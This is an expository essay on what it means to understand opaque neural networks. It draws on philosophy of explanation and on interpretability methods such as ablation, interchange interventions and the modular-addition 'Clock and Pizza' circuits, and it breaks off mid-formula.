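# What It Means to Understand an Opaque Machine Learning Model, and Whether Understanding Reduces Surprise

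## Why a trained model is opaque even to its makers

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Most current models, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions full of adjustable numbers that an automatic procedure sets. Anyone with a copy of a network can print all of its numbers, but the people who built it often cannot say why it gave a particular answer or what it will do with a new kind of request. Researchers call this opacity, and they call the work of making a trained model's workings or behaviour understandable to people interpretability. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* quotes Joel Dudley, who helped build a network that predicts disease from hospital records: "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".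 According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly, it is often hard "even for developers" to predict how and why general-purpose models acquire new capabilities and behave as they do.

### A network small enough to read

An exercise from the University of Waterloo uses a network with only nine adjustable numbers. The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. The inputs go to two intermediate, or "hidden", neurons, whose results go to a single output neuron. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias, which can count as one more weight), and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). When the exercise begins, the first hidden neuron computes h₁ = σ(1 + x₁ −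 x₂), the second h₂ = σ(1 − x₁ + x₂), and the output neuron σ(1 − h₁ − h₂).

When the inputs are 0 and 1, the first hidden neuron outputs σ(0) = 0.5, the second outputs σ(2) = 0.881, and the network outputs σ(−0.381) = 0.406. The intermediate values, here 0.5 and 0.881, are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed.

The right answer was 1, so the network's output of 0.406 is too low. Training reduces this error through a procedure called gradient descent. A loss function measures the error, here as half the squared gap between the output and the right answer. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With the exercise's step size of 0.1, the output neuron's bias rises from 1 to 1.014 and its two weights go from −1 to −0.993 and −0.987. The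 hidden neurons' weights move by less than 0.004, or not at all. The network now outputs 0.413 on the same input. Training a large model means repeating this an enormous number of times on other examples, and no person chooses a weight at any point.

What did the network do before that step? With two binary inputs there are only four cases to run.

| Inputs | First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron | Output |
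|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.386 |
| 1, 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.386 |
| 1, 0 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.406 |
| 0, 1 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.406 |

The network already gives the mixed pairs slightly higher outputs than the matching ones, although every output is below one half and so rounds to "no". The two hidden neurons respond to the difference between the inputs in opposite directions. The squashing function flattens as totals grow, so when the inputs differ, one neuron gains 0.150 and the other loses 0.231. Their sum falls, and because the output neuron subtracts that sum, the output goes up.

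The list of nine weights doesn't include that explanation. Someone has to run the cases, notice the pattern and work out what produces it, which takes a few minutes for this network. A deep network can have hundreds of layers and, by Sullivan's count, hundreds of millions of adjustable weights. Large language models have far more weights, and nobody can list all the inputs a chatbot might receive.

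In interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input, or of the model's computation, that the activations represent. In this network, "the inputs differ" is a feature. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as the two hidden neurons and their links to the output. Ablation means removing or neutralising a part to see what changes. Fixing the first hidden neuron at 0 changes the output to 0.622 for the pair 1, 0 and 0.530 for the pair 0, 1. The matching pairs fall between them at 0.567, so the network no longer separates mixed from matching pairs, which shows that the neuron was necessary to the computation. In large networks a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large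 set.

An input is in-distribution if it is of the kind that the training data contained, and out-of-distribution otherwise. For a network trained only on zeros and ones, the pair 5, 0 would be out-of-distribution. A record of past behaviour helps least with such inputs.

### Kinds of opacity

Some opacity has nothing to do with neural networks. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper, as summarised by Doboszewski and Elder in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), lists corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity as separate sources of opacity. COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, seems to be opaque purely because of secrecy. Its owner does not let outsiders inspect it, though its documentation suggests that they could understand it if they had access. Disclosure would remove that kind of opacity, and education would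 address technical illiteracy, but neither helps the builders of a neural network, who already have the access and the expertise.

The best-known definition of the remaining opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Humphreys considered simulations opaque in this sense because they run through too many steps too fast for any person or group to reproduce. He cited the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature.

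The water example arguably fits neural networks better than the definition does. Every step is available on the tape, but we have no way to see anything in them. Beisbart (2021) makes a related complaint in *Opacity thought through*, that Humphreys never settles which elements are relevant. If they are large chunks of the computation, there are few enough for a scientist to know, while if they are single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. The nine-weight network supports this version, because a reader who has followed the arithmetic knows every element and may still have needed the paragraph about flattening to see why mixed pairs score higher.

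Knowledge of a computational system can be missing at different levels. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes knowing which algorithm a program carries out (functional transparency), knowing how the code realises that algorithm (structural transparency), and knowing what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data (run transparency). A scientist can have any of these without the others. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and studying the algorithm or the code would not expose the error. Cosmologists who knew what two standard software packages were supposed to compute found coding errors only when they compared the packages' results.

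Machine learning adds a complication because it involves two algorithms. Engineers wrote the learning algorithm and know it well, but it produces a second algorithm, the procedure that the trained network follows. Creel grants that for a smaller network, an engineer with the weights and the input could trace thousands of neurons' responses to a new image and so predict how the network will classify it. The engineer would still lack functional transparency, because they would not know how the learned algorithm produces the classification or how much each neuron contributed. The prediction is also rather hollow, since the engineer gets it by carrying out the network's own computation.

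Training itself can be opaque. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) uses "learning opacity" for the lack of understanding of how the weights evolve during training and of the phenomena that appear along the way, such as how fast the process settles and what sort of solution it reaches. Engineers have the complete rule for this process, so the opacity cannot come from a lack of access. Stein and Raidl look for the cause in properties that training shares with complex systems in nature. A one-line rule from population biology shows how a small change in the starting point of such a system can lead to a very different result. If x is repeatedly replaced by 4x(1 − x), ten rounds turn 0.51 into 0.530 but 0.52 into 0.996.

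Training is sensitive to its starting point, though the method of drawing the initial weights matters more than their exact values. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, a network settled on a solution under one method but not under another that differed in a single parameter. Training also involves feedback, because the change to each weight depends on the current values of potentially all the others, and each change alters the slopes that determine the next. In the Waterloo exercise, the corrections to the hidden neurons' weights depend on the output neuron's weights, and both then change. Training is also sensitive to its data, sometimes extremely so. In one case, a change to one training image, too slight for the eye to detect, led to a network that reversed its predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

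Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because networks would not learn as they do without the properties that make them opaque. They add that the search for ways to reduce it, other than building interpretable models from the outset, "might be a pipe dream". Their evidence seems to me to support the claim about training much better than the claim about the search.

It shows that practitioners struggle to predict how a training run will go. But a finished network is fixed, and the explanation of what the nine weights above compute would be the same no matter how they arose.

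Some philosophers doubt that opacity has to matter for trust. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable without understanding its inner workings, as long as other methods provide independent checks on its results. That condition is hard to meet outside astronomy. When a language model gets a kind of request that nobody has tried, there is often no second method to supply the right answer.

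### What there is to understand

Understanding a model can mean explaining a single output (such as why the network flagged a particular mole), grasping the whole model, knowing how training produced it, or learning about the part of the world it models.

It is easy to confuse understanding one output with understanding the whole model. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, call an interpretation local if it concerns which parts of a single data point affect the prediction, and global if it concerns which features matter in general. Successful local interpretations do not add up to a global one. Creel points out that a program may have one path that anyone can trace, such as a failure case that immediately produces an error message, and be obscure everywhere else.

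*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) distinguishes "model understanding" from "phenomenon understanding", and Sullivan argues that a scientist can have the second with little of the first. On this view, the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, is very transparent. Coins of two types sit on a checkerboard, a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type, and the board ends up segregated. But whether the model explains any real city depends on why people actually move house, which researchers did not test until many years later.

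Sullivan compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The first identifies melanoma from photographs. Doctors already know much about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding. The second, Dudley's network, was trained on the records of some 700,000 patients. It is a middling case because it seems partly to track physicians' decisions to order a test rather than the disease itself. The third predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, and its builders offered it as support for a theory about prenatal hormones. But it picks up, among other things, grooming habits and conventions for profile pictures, which have no bearing on hormones. So people can learn different amounts about the world from networks that are about equally opaque.

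Opacity may matter more to science than Sullivan allows, but the comparison justifies setting aside link uncertainty as a problem for researchers in medicine or sociology to solve. The problem of opacity concerns the model's outputs, the model as a whole and its training.

For the nine-weight network, we can have the table of outputs, the full arithmetic, an account of two neurons with opposing effects, and the short description "a faint exclusive or". These are all consistent, and nobody needs to decide which one counts as understanding the network. With a large model, a person may have one of these without the others, so it matters what would count as understanding and whether it would make the model's next behavior less surprising.

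## What understanding is, and how it differs from explanation and knowledge

Philosophers of science use the word "explanation" for a set of statements with a certain structure, such as an argument that ends in the fact to be explained. An explanation can exist in a book that nobody reads, whereas knowledge and understanding are states of a person. Knowledge can be easy to get and can come in isolated pieces, while understanding usually takes more work and involves seeing how things connect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) draws this contrast with the example of someone who knows from a glance out of the window that it is raining, but has no idea why or when it will stop.

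There are also several kinds of understanding. Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, separates understanding *that* the cat is on the mat from understanding *why* it is there, and both from understanding a theory, which means being able to use it to explain other things. Historians of chemistry understand phlogiston theory, the abandoned idea that burning releases a special substance, although the theorists who believed it did not understand burning. Elgin (2023), in *An Anatomy of Understanding*, contrasts the kind of understanding a sentence can express with "objectual" understanding of a whole subject. With the nine-weight network, we can try to understand why it output 0.406 for one pair of inputs, or we can try to understand the network as a whole.

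Carl Hempel, who shaped the modern theory of explanation, was wary of understanding as a topic because a poor explanation can leave its audience fully satisfied. Henk de Regt later distinguished the feeling of understanding from understanding itself and argued that a person can have either without the other, but this distinction leaves open what understanding is.

### Five accounts

Strevens's "simple view" holds that a person understands why something happens if and only if they grasp a correct explanation of it. Young-earth creationists may fully grasp their story of how a great flood carved the Grand Canyon, but they don't understand how the canyon formed, because the story is false. Grasping an explanation also takes more than knowing it. Suppose someone knows Newton's laws and Kepler's laws of planetary motion, and learns from a reliable source that Newton's laws entail Kepler's, but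 can't see how. Strevens concludes that this person doesn't understand Kepler's laws.

In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), Khalifa argues for revising, rather than abandoning, the older view that understanding is simply knowledge of an explanation. He holds that understanding comes in degrees, and that it improves as a person learns more of the relevant explanations and as their knowledge comes to resemble that of a scientist who has compared those explanations with their rivals.

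In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills makes ability central to understanding. If q is the reason why p is true, someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in their own words, infer p from q, and give q as the reason when told that p. They can also do this for similar cases. Sullivan, in *Understanding* (2018), accepts that such abilities are part of understanding but argues that they are the kind ordinary knowledge involves, not practical know-how. If Sullivan is right, Hills and Khalifa disagree less than they seem to.

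de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, start from theories. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) sets out their two linked criteria. We can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences, qualitatively, without exact calculation. As *Technological Understanding* (2025) stresses, intelligibility is therefore not a property of the theory alone, because it depends on the skills of the people who use it. It can also depend on their tools. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of data visualisation, which can make a model more intelligible.

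The nine-weight network illustrates the criterion. It separates mixed from matching pairs only because its squashing function flattens. Someone who understands the mechanism can see at once that if each hidden neuron passed on its total without flattening it, one neuron's gain would cancel the other's loss, and the network would give all four pairs the same output.

Elgin argues that understanding a subject cannot consist only of true beliefs, because science gives us understanding through models, idealisations and distortions. She calls a model "true enough" when it is good enough for the purpose it serves.

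The ideal gas model sets the long-range forces between molecules to zero, which is literally false. Strevens replies that a physicist who uses the model is in effect making a true claim, that these forces make no difference to the approximate truth of Boyle's law (that a gas's pressure rises as its volume shrinks). For neural networks, the two positions lead to nearly the same test, which is whether what a simplified account leaves out makes a difference to the behaviour in question.

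### An oracle, a lookup table and a borrowed explanation

Three cases show how these accounts differ. The first is an oracle that correctly predicts every output of a network but explains nothing. The second is a lookup table that lists every possible input with its output. The third is a person who repeats an expert's correct explanation word for word but can't use it. The philosophers above mostly discuss cases like the third, so the verdicts in this table on the other two are inferences from their definitions.

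| Understanding as | Oracle | Lookup table | Repeated explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping a correct explanation (Strevens) | No, there is nothing to grasp | No, it gives outputs without reasons | No, the person knows it but does not grasp it |
| Knowing a correct explanation (Khalifa) | No | No | Yes, to a low degree |
| Ability to draw and adapt conclusions (Hills) | No | No, though its owner can answer some what-if questions | No |
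| Recognising consequences without calculation (de Regt and Dieks) | No, there is no theory | No, unless the reader finds a pattern | No |
| A grasp of the subject that may rest on falsehoods (Elgin) | No | No, though every entry is true | Hardly any |

Anyone with a copy of a network has something close to the oracle, because running the copy on an input shows the network's output in advance. None of the accounts counts this as understanding, and it doesn't help with inputs that nobody thinks to try.

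The lookup table is a harder case for ability accounts. A common test of understanding is whether someone can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The table's owner can find the right row and say what the output would have been if the second input had been 1. If understanding were only the ability to answer such questions, the owner would have it. Hills can reply that the owner never draws a conclusion from a reason, since the table contains no reasons. De Regt and Dieks can reply that retrieving a consequence is different from recognising it. The table also has no rows for a network with altered weights, so the owner can't use it to answer the question about removing the flattening.

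With four rows, a reader will soon notice that mixed pairs score higher, and then has a small theory as well as a table. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, the table would have 2⁷⁸⁴ rows, about 10²³⁶, which is too many for a reader to find a pattern this way. Every row would be true, so the table must lack something other than truth. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, uses the opposite example of a subway map, which gets the distances and the tunnels wrong so that passengers can understand the system.

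The accounts really disagree only about borrowed explanations. Hills imagines that Mary, who has thought hard about vegetarianism, tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel, and Eleanor accepts this. On a knowledge account, Eleanor now knows why it is wrong (assuming Mary is right), and it is hard to say what else she would need to understand why. Hills answers that Eleanor may be unable to apply the reason to a slightly different case, such as meat from a farm that isn't cruel. Páez describes someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth but has never thought about how. This person knows why the earth is warming but can't say what would happen if all human activity stopped or if a volcano the size of Krakatoa erupted.

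Khalifa's answer, that such people understand a little, seems a reasonable description of how we talk. It matters less for someone who has to rely on a network, because this low-grade understanding lacks what they would want to use.

A person can use an explanation competently and still miss something, which is a problem for ability accounts. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, describes a biology student who wants to pass an exam on population genetics. Biologists often use an "effective population" smaller than the real one in their models, to correct for simplifying assumptions such as random mating. The student memorises the formulas and when to use each, and gets the standard problems right, but doesn't know why the model needs a different number at all. So when we ask whether someone can use an explanation, we also have to ask on which cases, and how far those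 are from the ones they practised on. Strevens proposes that a person grasps a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. Recognising instances is an ability, so Strevens, the leading defender of the simple view, has moved some way towards his opponents.

### Applying the accounts to neural networks

Páez argues that researchers who want to make AI explainable should aim for understanding instead of explanation. An explanation in the traditional sense has to be true and give the real causes or laws behind an event. Páez thinks opaque networks cannot be explained this way, because nobody can trace a particular success or failure to particular causal paths inside them. Understanding does not have to meet the same standard, so a simplified model that roughly copies the network's behaviour, such as a decision tree, can provide it. A good simplified model matches the network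 closely enough, comes with a clear statement of where it fails, and makes sense to its intended users, such as doctors or parole officers, without requiring them to become computer scientists.

This is a pragmatic account, because what counts as success depends partly on who is asking and why. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, similarly count a reason as a practical explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. "The algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a true reason why a bank refused a loan, but it doesn't help the applicant do anything about it.

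To understand why a network refused a loan, we have to be able to say what it would have done with a different application, and Páez argues that this depends on some grasp of how the model works. Understanding a single decision is therefore a local version of understanding the model. A purely functional understanding, which covers only how outputs vary with inputs, would mean trusting the model as one trusts an oracle.

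The strongest reply to Páez is that the argument concedes too readily that true explanations of opaque models are inaccessible. Part of Páez's case is that randomness enters into the selection of data, training and evaluation. But a finished network is fixed, and researchers can read its weights and interfere with any part of it. For example, fixing one hidden neuron of the nine-weight network at 0 established a true causal fact about that network. Finding all such facts about a large network may be hopelessly laborious, but that doesn't make true explanations impossible in principle. Páez's remarks on experiments are also hard to reconcile. Páez calls tinkering with a system an obvious source of causal knowledge, but later says that users who vary a model's parameters and watch its decisions are not doing "genuine counterfactual reasoning". The later remark seems too strong, since a scientist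 who varies one thing at a time often learns what depends on what.

Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher take almost the opposite view in *What Is Interpretability?* (2021). They apply four standard philosophical accounts of explanation to neural networks and find that networks satisfy them as well as any other scientific phenomenon. On Hempel's account, for example, an explanation can be an argument from laws and initial conditions to the event being explained. The weights, the inputs and the rules of arithmetic entail that the nine-weight network outputs 0.406, and the same kind of derivation exists for a network of any size. A more complex network has a longer explanation, but it is still an explanation. In their view, people interpret an explanation by using it to produce another one that is easier to understand.

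This separates two questions that Páez conflates, whether an explanation exists and whether anyone can follow it. But it sets a very low bar for what counts as an explanation. A derivation with billions of steps includes every number, whether or not it made a difference to the output. On Strevens's theory, only what made a difference to an event explains it, so a full derivation leaves most of the explaining undone. The original problem also remains, because people who complained that networks are unexplainable can now complain that the explanations are uninterpretable.

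A popular technique called LIME produces simplified explanations of a network's decisions. It changes an input slightly many times, records how the decision changes, and fits a simple formula that lists the most influential parts of the input. The formula works nothing like the network, and critics object that it is a rationalisation, a plausible story about a decision that the network reached in some other way. Will Fleisher answers this objection in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) by applying Elgin's view of science to software. He compares such formulas to idealised scientific models, which also misrepresent their targets but still provide real understanding.

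Physicists have good evidence that the forces left out of the ideal gas model don't matter to Boyle's law, but users of LIME may have no such evidence about their formula. Oh, who defends after-the-fact explanations, cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that widely used methods of this kind can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a network behaves. Fleisher shows that falsehood alone does not disqualify an explanation, but someone still has to show, for each method and each purpose, that what the method leaves out is harmless, and nobody has done this for many methods.

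Maya Krishnan doubts that we need interpretability as often as people assume. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that the term has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that they usually want interpretability for some other purpose, such as justifying their reliance on a system, checking that it doesn't discriminate, or deciding what to do when it disagrees with a human expert. There are often more direct ways to do these things. To find out whether a hiring program disadvantages women, for instance, it may be more useful to examine its training data and compare its decisions about men and women than to study its weights.

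Krishnan is surely right about some cases, and Páez concedes that people who get book recommendations from Amazon don't need to know how they arise. But a network may have learned patterns that held in past data and will fail when circumstances change, and its past accuracy doesn't show which patterns will last. Páez argues that users need some understanding of the model to tell the difference. More varied testing can help, but testers have to think of the relevant variation first.

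### Choosing between explanations

Researchers who agree on what an explanation is may still explain the same network differently. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) first describes a case in which two teams published seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but with contradictory mechanisms. The paper's explanatory virtues framework lists properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

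The virtues apply only to mechanistic explanations, which must concern the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a continuous causal chain, and make testable predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science: Bayesian reasoning, Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing theories, David Deutsch's extension of Karl Popper, and Hempel's emphasis on laws. The last column of the table lists what each virtue implies for prediction.

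| Virtue | What it measures | Bearing on prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probability that the explanation gives to the data already in hand | Fit to the past only |
| Precision | Expected log-probability of the data if the explanation is true | Direct: predictions are narrow and risky |
| Prior | Probability of the explanation given background theory | Indirect |
| Descriptiveness, power | The parts of accuracy and precision that concern observations one at a time | As for accuracy and precision |
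| Co-explanation, unification | The parts that come from taking observations together | Direct: one output tells us about another |
| Fruitfulness | Probability given to data that nobody had when forming the explanation | Direct: this is predictive success |
| Consistency | Absence of contradictions | A precondition |
| Simplicity | Few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates the explanation | Indirect |
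| Falsifiability | Whether there are testable predictions | A precondition |
| Hard-to-varyness | Whether small edits would make the explanation worse | Indirect |
| Nomologicity | Appeal to general laws | Could extend predictions to other networks |

Co-explanation equals the log-probability of all the data together minus the sum of the log-probabilities of each item alone. Suppose an explanation implies that a network will give the same answer to two questions, with "yes" and "no" equally likely. Each "yes" alone has probability 1/2, and so does the pair. If the answers were independent, the pair would have probability 1/4. Seeing two yeses gives a co-explanation of log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit. Someone with this explanation can predict the second answer perfectly after seeing the first.

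Hard-to-varyness is meant to identify explanations that survive only because they can be adjusted. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its log accuracy minus its complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an example from Deutsch about the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth predicts that winter comes everywhere at once, which Australia's seasons contradict. But a storyteller could swap in other gods and motives and keep the same predictions. The explanation based on the tilt of the earth's axis can't be altered this way, and it correctly implies that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere.

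Ayonrinde and Jaburi also apply the framework to something close to the lookup table, the complete record of a network's computation on an input. The record is causal, accurate, precise and falsifiable, but they fault it for treating every input separately, compressing nothing, and making no novel predictions. The last criticism is fair for a single record, but the network's weights generate the correct record for any new input, so the weights would score perfectly on fruitfulness as defined. Like the oracle, the weights fall short of a good explanation because they lack simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and hard-to-varyness the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, although they admit that how to measure simplicity in this field is an open question.

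Fruitfulness depends on which new data we have in mind. In their scoring guide, a method gets partial credit for rewarding explanations that predict new data of the familiar kind, and full credit only if the predictions have to hold up on data chosen to break them. The out-of-distribution pair 5, 0 illustrates the difference for the nine-weight network. The four-row table has no entry for it, and "a faint exclusive or" gives no clear answer. But someone who knows about the flattening can reason that one hidden neuron will be close to its maximum of 1 and the other close to 0, so their sum will be about 1 and the output about one half. The actual output is 0.496.

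## Understanding the mechanism: circuits and causal tests

To predict the nine-weight network's output for the pair 5, 0, we had to use its mechanism, meaning what its parts compute and how they combine. Mechanistic interpretability is research into such mechanisms in trained networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use everyday cases to illustrate what counts as a mechanistic explanation. If someone says that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed a pen off the desk, they describe a chain of causes, but the aether doesn't exist. If they say that a metal rod expanded because metals expand when heated, they cite a true law but don't describe the process. A mechanistic explanation would be that the heated atoms vibrate more and so move further apart. For a neural network, as noted earlier, the explanation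 must also concern the network itself and be testable.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful, over a stated range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it implies at each layer match the network's activations there. The four-row table for the nine-weight network is perfectly behaviourally faithful, but it implies no values for the hidden neurons.

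### The swap test

In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues ask when a short algorithm that people can follow is a faithful simplification of a network's weights and activations, and not merely a plausible story. Their theory treats the algorithm and the network as causal models of the same thing at different levels of detail, much as a meteorologist describes a vast number of air molecules as a storm front.

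1. Write down an algorithm with named intermediate variables.
2. Assign each variable to a set of activations, with a rule for reading its value from them.
3. Run both the algorithm and the network on a "base" input and on a different "source" input.
4. Copy one variable's value from the source run into the base run of the algorithm. Copy the matching activations in the network. Let both runs finish and compare the answers.

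Researchers call step 4 an interchange intervention. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps on which the two answers agree. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness.

The nine-weight network is small enough for us to try every swap. We count an output above 0.4 as "yes", so mixed pairs give yes (0.406) and matching pairs give no (0.386). The candidate algorithm has two variables, A and B. A is true if only x₂ is 1, B is true if only x₁ is 1, and the algorithm outputs yes if A or B is true. We assign A to the first hidden neuron and B to the second, and for both we read a value of 0.500 as true and anything higher as false.

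We use 1, 1 as the base and 0, 1 as the source. A and B are both false for the base, so the algorithm outputs no. If we copy A from the source, A becomes true and the output changes to yes. In the network, we copy 0.500 into the first neuron and leave the second at 0.731. The output is σ(1 − 0.500 − 0.731) = 0.442, which is also a yes. Swaps can produce only the combinations below, because the two neurons affect the output equally.

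| Values in the two hidden neurons | Algorithm's answer | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 and 0.500 | Yes | 0.500 |
| 0.500 and 0.731 | Yes | 0.442 |
| 0.500 and 0.881 | Yes | 0.406 |
| 0.731 and 0.731 | No | 0.386 |
| 0.731 and 0.881 | No | 0.352 |
| 0.881 and 0.881 | No | 0.318 |

The algorithm passes every swap, including ones that create states no real input produces, such as 0.500 in both neurons. The swaps show what the first neuron carries, whereas the earlier ablation, which fixed it at 0, showed only that the network needed it. The algorithm fully accounts for the yes-or-no answer but not for the number. It doesn't explain why 0.318 is lower than 0.386, because it doesn't distinguish 0.731 from 0.881. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that we can only ever interpret a network at a given scale of precision.

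In larger networks, researchers often make the swap without a full algorithm in mind, to find out where a network handles some piece of information. This is called activation patching. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with a network that classifies sounds. While it processed a recording of rain, they replaced the output of one module in its first block with the output the same module had produced for a vacuum cleaner. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed. Making the same swap in only the second or only the third block also changed the answer. So a successful swap shows that a component can carry the information, but not that the information is found only there.

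### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known complete mechanistic explanation is of a network that does addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, converts each input symbol to a list of numbers called an embedding. It then combines information from different positions in a step called attention and passes the result through a layer of ordinary neurons. This transformer had one such layer, with 512 neurons. It scored each of the 113 possible answers and output the one with the highest score.

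Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed success is called grokking, and the explanation had to account for it.

The algorithm they found treats numbers as positions on a circle, as a clock does. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The angles add up to 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, or one o'clock. The network does this with sines and cosines. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding converts a to cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b likewise. The attention step and the neurons then combine them according to two school identities:

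cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The last step scores each candidate answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here when c is the right answer. With k = 1, the next number would score 0.998, almost as high. The network adds the cosines for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2, because all five cosines peak at the right answer and mostly cancel or turn negative elsewhere.

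Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this. The embedding made noticeable use of only six of the 56 possible frequencies (values of k), and later parts of the network used five of those six. The weights between the neurons and the output scores almost exactly matched a sine and a cosine at each of these five frequencies, which gives ten directions in the space of activations. Along each direction, the formula for cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. The researchers also replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss. Lower loss is better, and uniform guessing gives about 4.7.

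| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

The network performed better when the researchers deleted everything that was irrelevant according to the explanation. This result would be unlikely if the explanation were plausible but wrong. The explanation is not quite complete, since 79 neurons didn't fit the formulas well enough and the researchers left them unchanged.

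The explanation also showed that the network's sudden jump in accuracy on new pairs followed a long, gradual change. If the network first memorises and later calculates, removing the five frequencies should do little harm early in training and a lot of harm later. Nanda and colleagues checked this on copies of the network saved at different stages. The network memorised for the first 1,400 passes. The circular mechanism formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. The network then shed the memorised answers, because its training penalised large weights, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply.

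This makes grokking less mysterious, but the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't have predicted when the jump would come. To measure progress, they had to know which five frequencies the network would end up using, and they learned that from the finished network.

### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks that learn this task look at least partly similar. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies in which the numbers ended up arranged on a circle, and *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same algorithm in a network of a different design. But networks can use a circle in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and found some that seemed to follow a different procedure, which they called the Pizza. They called the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the Clock.

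The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15 degrees. Doubling this gives 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The method needs no multiplication of one input by the other, but it has a weakness. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. In general, the closer together a and b are, the further the average lies from the centre and the easier it is to read. The score for an answer c is therefore

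|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

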